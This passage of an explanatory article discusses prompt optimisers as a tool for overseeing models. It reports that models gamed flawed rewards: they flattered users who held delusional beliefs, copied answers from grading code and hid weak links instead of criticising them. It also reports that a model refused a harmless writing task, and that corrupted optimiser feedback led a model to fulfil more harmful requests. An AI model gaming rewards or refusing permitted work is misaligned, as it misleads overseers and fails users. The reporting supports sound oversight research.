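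Biddulph and Carroll measured this over many prompts by having GPT-5 look at the test examples on which a model had hacked and judge whether an intention to hack appeared in the prompt, or in the trained model's reasoning. Among models that hacked often, the intention appeared more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning in all three settings. The gap was widest for word chains, where the trained models mentioned the hack in their reasoning about 1 per cent of the time.

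This result may be circular, because three of the four versions of GEPA in the experiment included an instruction for the optimiser model to look for reward hacks and write them down. Optimiser models otherwise seemed unlikely to suggest any. Without the instruction, GEPA still did better than reasoning in the word-chain setting, but by a much smaller margin. Prompts that caused frequent hacking stated the hack 32 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent with the instruction. The 32 per cent comes from a single run, because GEPA rarely found the hack without the instruction. In the hinted questions, where it usually found the hack anyway, the instruction made almost no difference.

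Judging the reasoning was also harder than judging the prompts. When Claude Opus 5 re-judged 500 prompts and 500 pieces of reasoning that GPT-5 had judged, the two disagreed on 4 per cent of the prompts and 18 per cent of the reasoning. A model might write that it needs to understand why the user says A, and then answer A, without saying that one led to the other. Prompts usually contain a direct order. If Claude Opus 5 was right every time, the trained models' reasoning revealed about 75 per cent of the sycophancy at the highest hacking rates, rather than the 45 per cent GPT-5 found, but the prompts would still have revealed more.

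*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses GEPA's prompts in a similar way. Neither GEPA nor the agents in that study received the label that marked a case as unsafe, but the optimised prompts show that GEPA had found other signals that predict the label. A score alone would have shown only that the agents were doing better.

### Deleting the hack

If a person can find the hack in a prompt, they can also take it out. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitisation. In the experiments Gemini 3 Pro did the editing, with a description of the hack to remove and instructions to leave everything else alone. Here is what it did to another of the sycophancy prompts, one that Claude Opus 4.5 had written:

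| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting users | Decide from earlier conversations whether the user trusts AI | Deleted |
| Trusting users | Begin with "Yes, absolutely" and support the belief with spiritual and psychological theories | Deleted |
| Sceptical users | Show empathy, say there is no scientific evidence, explain the psychology and recommend a professional | Kept, and now applies to every user |

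In all three settings, sanitisation lowered the flawed reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. The word-chain results are the most detailed:

| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised by GEPA | 0.39 | 47% |
| Sanitised with a description of the hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sanitised with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

The true reward here is the average of the quality of the word chains and the share of replies with honest self-criticism. The hacking rate is the share of replies without such criticism, so one can calculate chain quality from the true reward and the hacking rate. Chain quality was 0.25 before sanitisation and 0.23 after. The whole improvement in true reward therefore came from more honest replies, and the chains got hardly any worse, which supports the claim that sanitisation keeps the legitimate gains.

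However, those gains can be small. One prompt for the hinted questions contained only an order to follow the hint and a rule about the answer's format, so sanitisation left just the format rule.

In one setting, Gemini 3 Pro left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" when given only a general definition of reward hacking (last row of the table). Such instructions look harmless unless the editor knows that every user asks for a critique. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Someone who reviews a prompt should probably read a sample of user messages alongside it.

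The sanitised sycophancy prompt also has a problem that the true reward can't detect. The prompt applies to all "metaphysical, spiritual, paranoid, or existential questions", so a user who asked about life after death would hear that there is no scientific evidence for it and that a therapist might help. The true reward gives points for both statements. Biddulph and Carroll say that this reward only stands in for their real preferences and that maximising it would be undesirable. Sanitisation removes a known hack, but the remaining instructions are still shaped by an imperfect metric.

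### What can stay hidden

Reading an optimised prompt shows what optimisation added, but may not show what the target model was already doing. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model rarely criticised its own work whatever the prompt said. Telling it not to would not have raised the score, so the prompts GEPA produced didn't contain that instruction. Reading the prompt could likewise miss flattery if the model already flatters users.

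Sanitisation also sometimes removed the order to hack but left phrases that had supported it, and in these cases hacking fell but didn't stop. One prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model kept copying answers from the grading code at an elevated rate. Another told the model to use words like "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID", and the model then responded to delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such phrases are odd. That seems right for these two, but it's less clear that anyone would notice one odd phrase in a 1,500-word prompt.

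Two reasonable instructions can together have the same effect. Some prompts from the early word-chain setting instructed the model never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long. When no good three-word chain existed, the model typically used a weak link and didn't mention that it was weak.

In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as RL did, although RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the target model. In the word-chain setting, showing the optimiser model the RL-trained model's answers raised GEPA's average reward by 0.18, bringing it closer to RL's. This offers a way to find out what a trained model has learned, by having an optimiser describe it in a prompt. But if the prompt earns less reward than the trained model, it may leave out some of what the model learned.

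### Does the model obey the prompt?

One of the hints in the multiple-choice setting was a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant had already given an answer. GEPA's prompts told the target model to repeat that answer, but the user's message told it not to "anchor" on its previous response, and the model often followed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll removed that instruction from the user's message, one prompt's reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. Ignoring the system prompt was good in this case, because it was telling the model to hack, but a user's message may also override a good system prompt.

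Even without such a conflict, a model may not follow every rule in a long prompt. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 20 models write business reports that had to include as many as 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68 per cent.

That limit has since moved a long way. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test. Three models from the original study gave much the same results as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize, which sells software for monitoring LLM applications, had to make the lists longer:

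| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half at 5,000, and often refused the task altogether |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99 per cent at 5,000, apart from one dip, then sometimes stopped partway and explained that the task was impractical |

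The refusals by Claude Opus 4.7 seem to come from a safety filter that reacted to combinations of words, not from a failure to keep track of the words. There were few runs, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in the whole project, but the improvement is far too large to be noise.

The moderation prompt's forty rules are hardly comparable with the 5,000 words, because including a word such as "revenue" in a report takes no judgement, is easy to check, and rarely gets in the way of including another, such as "logistics". Rules that constrain the same text are harder to combine. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested older models on writing code in a required style. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, and Claude 3.5 did so 97 per cent of the time. With five other style rules in the prompt, the figures fell to 20 and 2 per cent. Newer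 models would surely do better, but the result shows that six rules of one kind can be harder to follow than hundreds of another.

The share of rules that a model follows can also make it look more reliable than it is. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* studies cases where many constraints must hold together. If forty rules apply to every reply and the model follows each one 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 45 per cent of its replies will follow all forty. Even GPT-5.5's 99 per cent means about 50 missing words out of 5,000, which hardly matters in a business report but matters a great deal if one of the missing items is the rule about threats.

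### Long conversations

Labelling comments is an easy case for a system prompt, because the model can label each comment in a new conversation. A chat assistant has to follow the same prompt for dozens of turns as the conversation grows.

*SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in conversations of 50 turns. Their accuracy fell even when they had to follow only one constraint, given in the first turn. When users added or replaced constraints at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27 per cent between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also got significantly worse.

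*IHBench* (2026) found a similar decline in voice agents that have to resume a set procedure after a caller interrupts them. Of 26 configurations, 24 became less likely to do the task well as the conversation went on. The odds of success fell by about 3 per cent with each user message, which would lower a success rate of 80 per cent to 69 per cent after 20 messages. Open-weight models declined about three times as fast as closed ones. The two exceptions, GPT Realtime 1.5 and 2, didn't decline, so an operator can look for a model that has less of this problem.

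The cause is less certain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One hypothesis is that the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that models can repeat their constraints correctly when asked and still violate them. An operator who asks an assistant what its rules are may therefore get a perfect answer from a model that is breaking them. The same paper cites more encouraging work from 2025 in which drift levelled off.

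Prompt optimisers mostly don't test for any of this. The experiments described so far generally score a prompt on single tasks, so a prompt that works in the first turn and fails in the thirtieth would get a perfect score. An optimiser could use long conversations as its training examples, but each evaluation would then take far more compute.

### Corrupted feedback

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that corrupting the scores and comments an optimiser learns from can also lead it to write unsafe prompts. They used TextGrad to improve a one-sentence system prompt, with GPT-4.1 as both target and optimiser, and measured how many of 300 harmful test requests the target fulfilled. It fulfilled about 7 per cent at the start, and corrupted feedback raised that share by as much as 48 percentage points. The increase is for the worst prompt at any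 step of a run, because nobody knows in advance when an operator will stop.

The choice of metric made a large difference even when nobody tampered with the feedback. In these runs, all the training examples were harmful requests. When the metric was a general rating of helpfulness, the optimiser model added safety instructions, and the target model became slightly safer. With two narrower measures of answer quality, the share of harmful requests the target model fulfilled rose by 16 and 18 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the general rating partly reflects harmlessness. A company could switch to a narrower measure of usefulness for good reasons and lose that protection without noticing.

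Zhao and colleagues tested a simple defence that marks where each user's text begins and ends, so that the optimiser model doesn't mistake something in that text for genuine feedback. Against one kind of corruption, it cut the largest rise from 23 points to 7, with no loss in the helpfulness score. It can't help if the scores themselves are false. For that case they suggest comparing several independent metrics and investigating large disagreements, but they haven't tested this.

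### What a written prompt offers an overseer

Someone responsible for a model can read an optimised prompt before anyone uses the model with it. The model produces a chain of thought only after it receives an input, so nobody can use one to check a rare case before it happens. Longer prompts are harder to read, but they can often be shortened. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide prompts into segments and test which ones it could remove. In every setting, prompts could be cut to less than half their length while keeping at least 95 per cent of their reward and stating the hack as clearly. Their prompts were at most a few thousand characters long, and a prompt full of rare exceptions would be riskier to shorten.

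An overseer can also compare two versions of a prompt with a program that marks every changed word, so they only have to read a sentence or two to review a local edit. They still have to think about what the sentence means, since a rewrite can swap a rule's condition and its consequence while keeping nearly all the words.

Changes to a prompt are easy to reverse. If the moderation team finds that a new rule about threats also flags crime novels, it can restore the old sentence and keep the other edits. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of a model's weights too, but that undoes all the training since then.

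None of this guarantees that the model follows the prompt. For a chat assistant, an overseer would also need to read actual conversations, particularly long ones and ones where the user argues back. Running the same conversations with the original prompt would help, because a fault that appears under both versions probably comes from the model and won't show up in any edit history.
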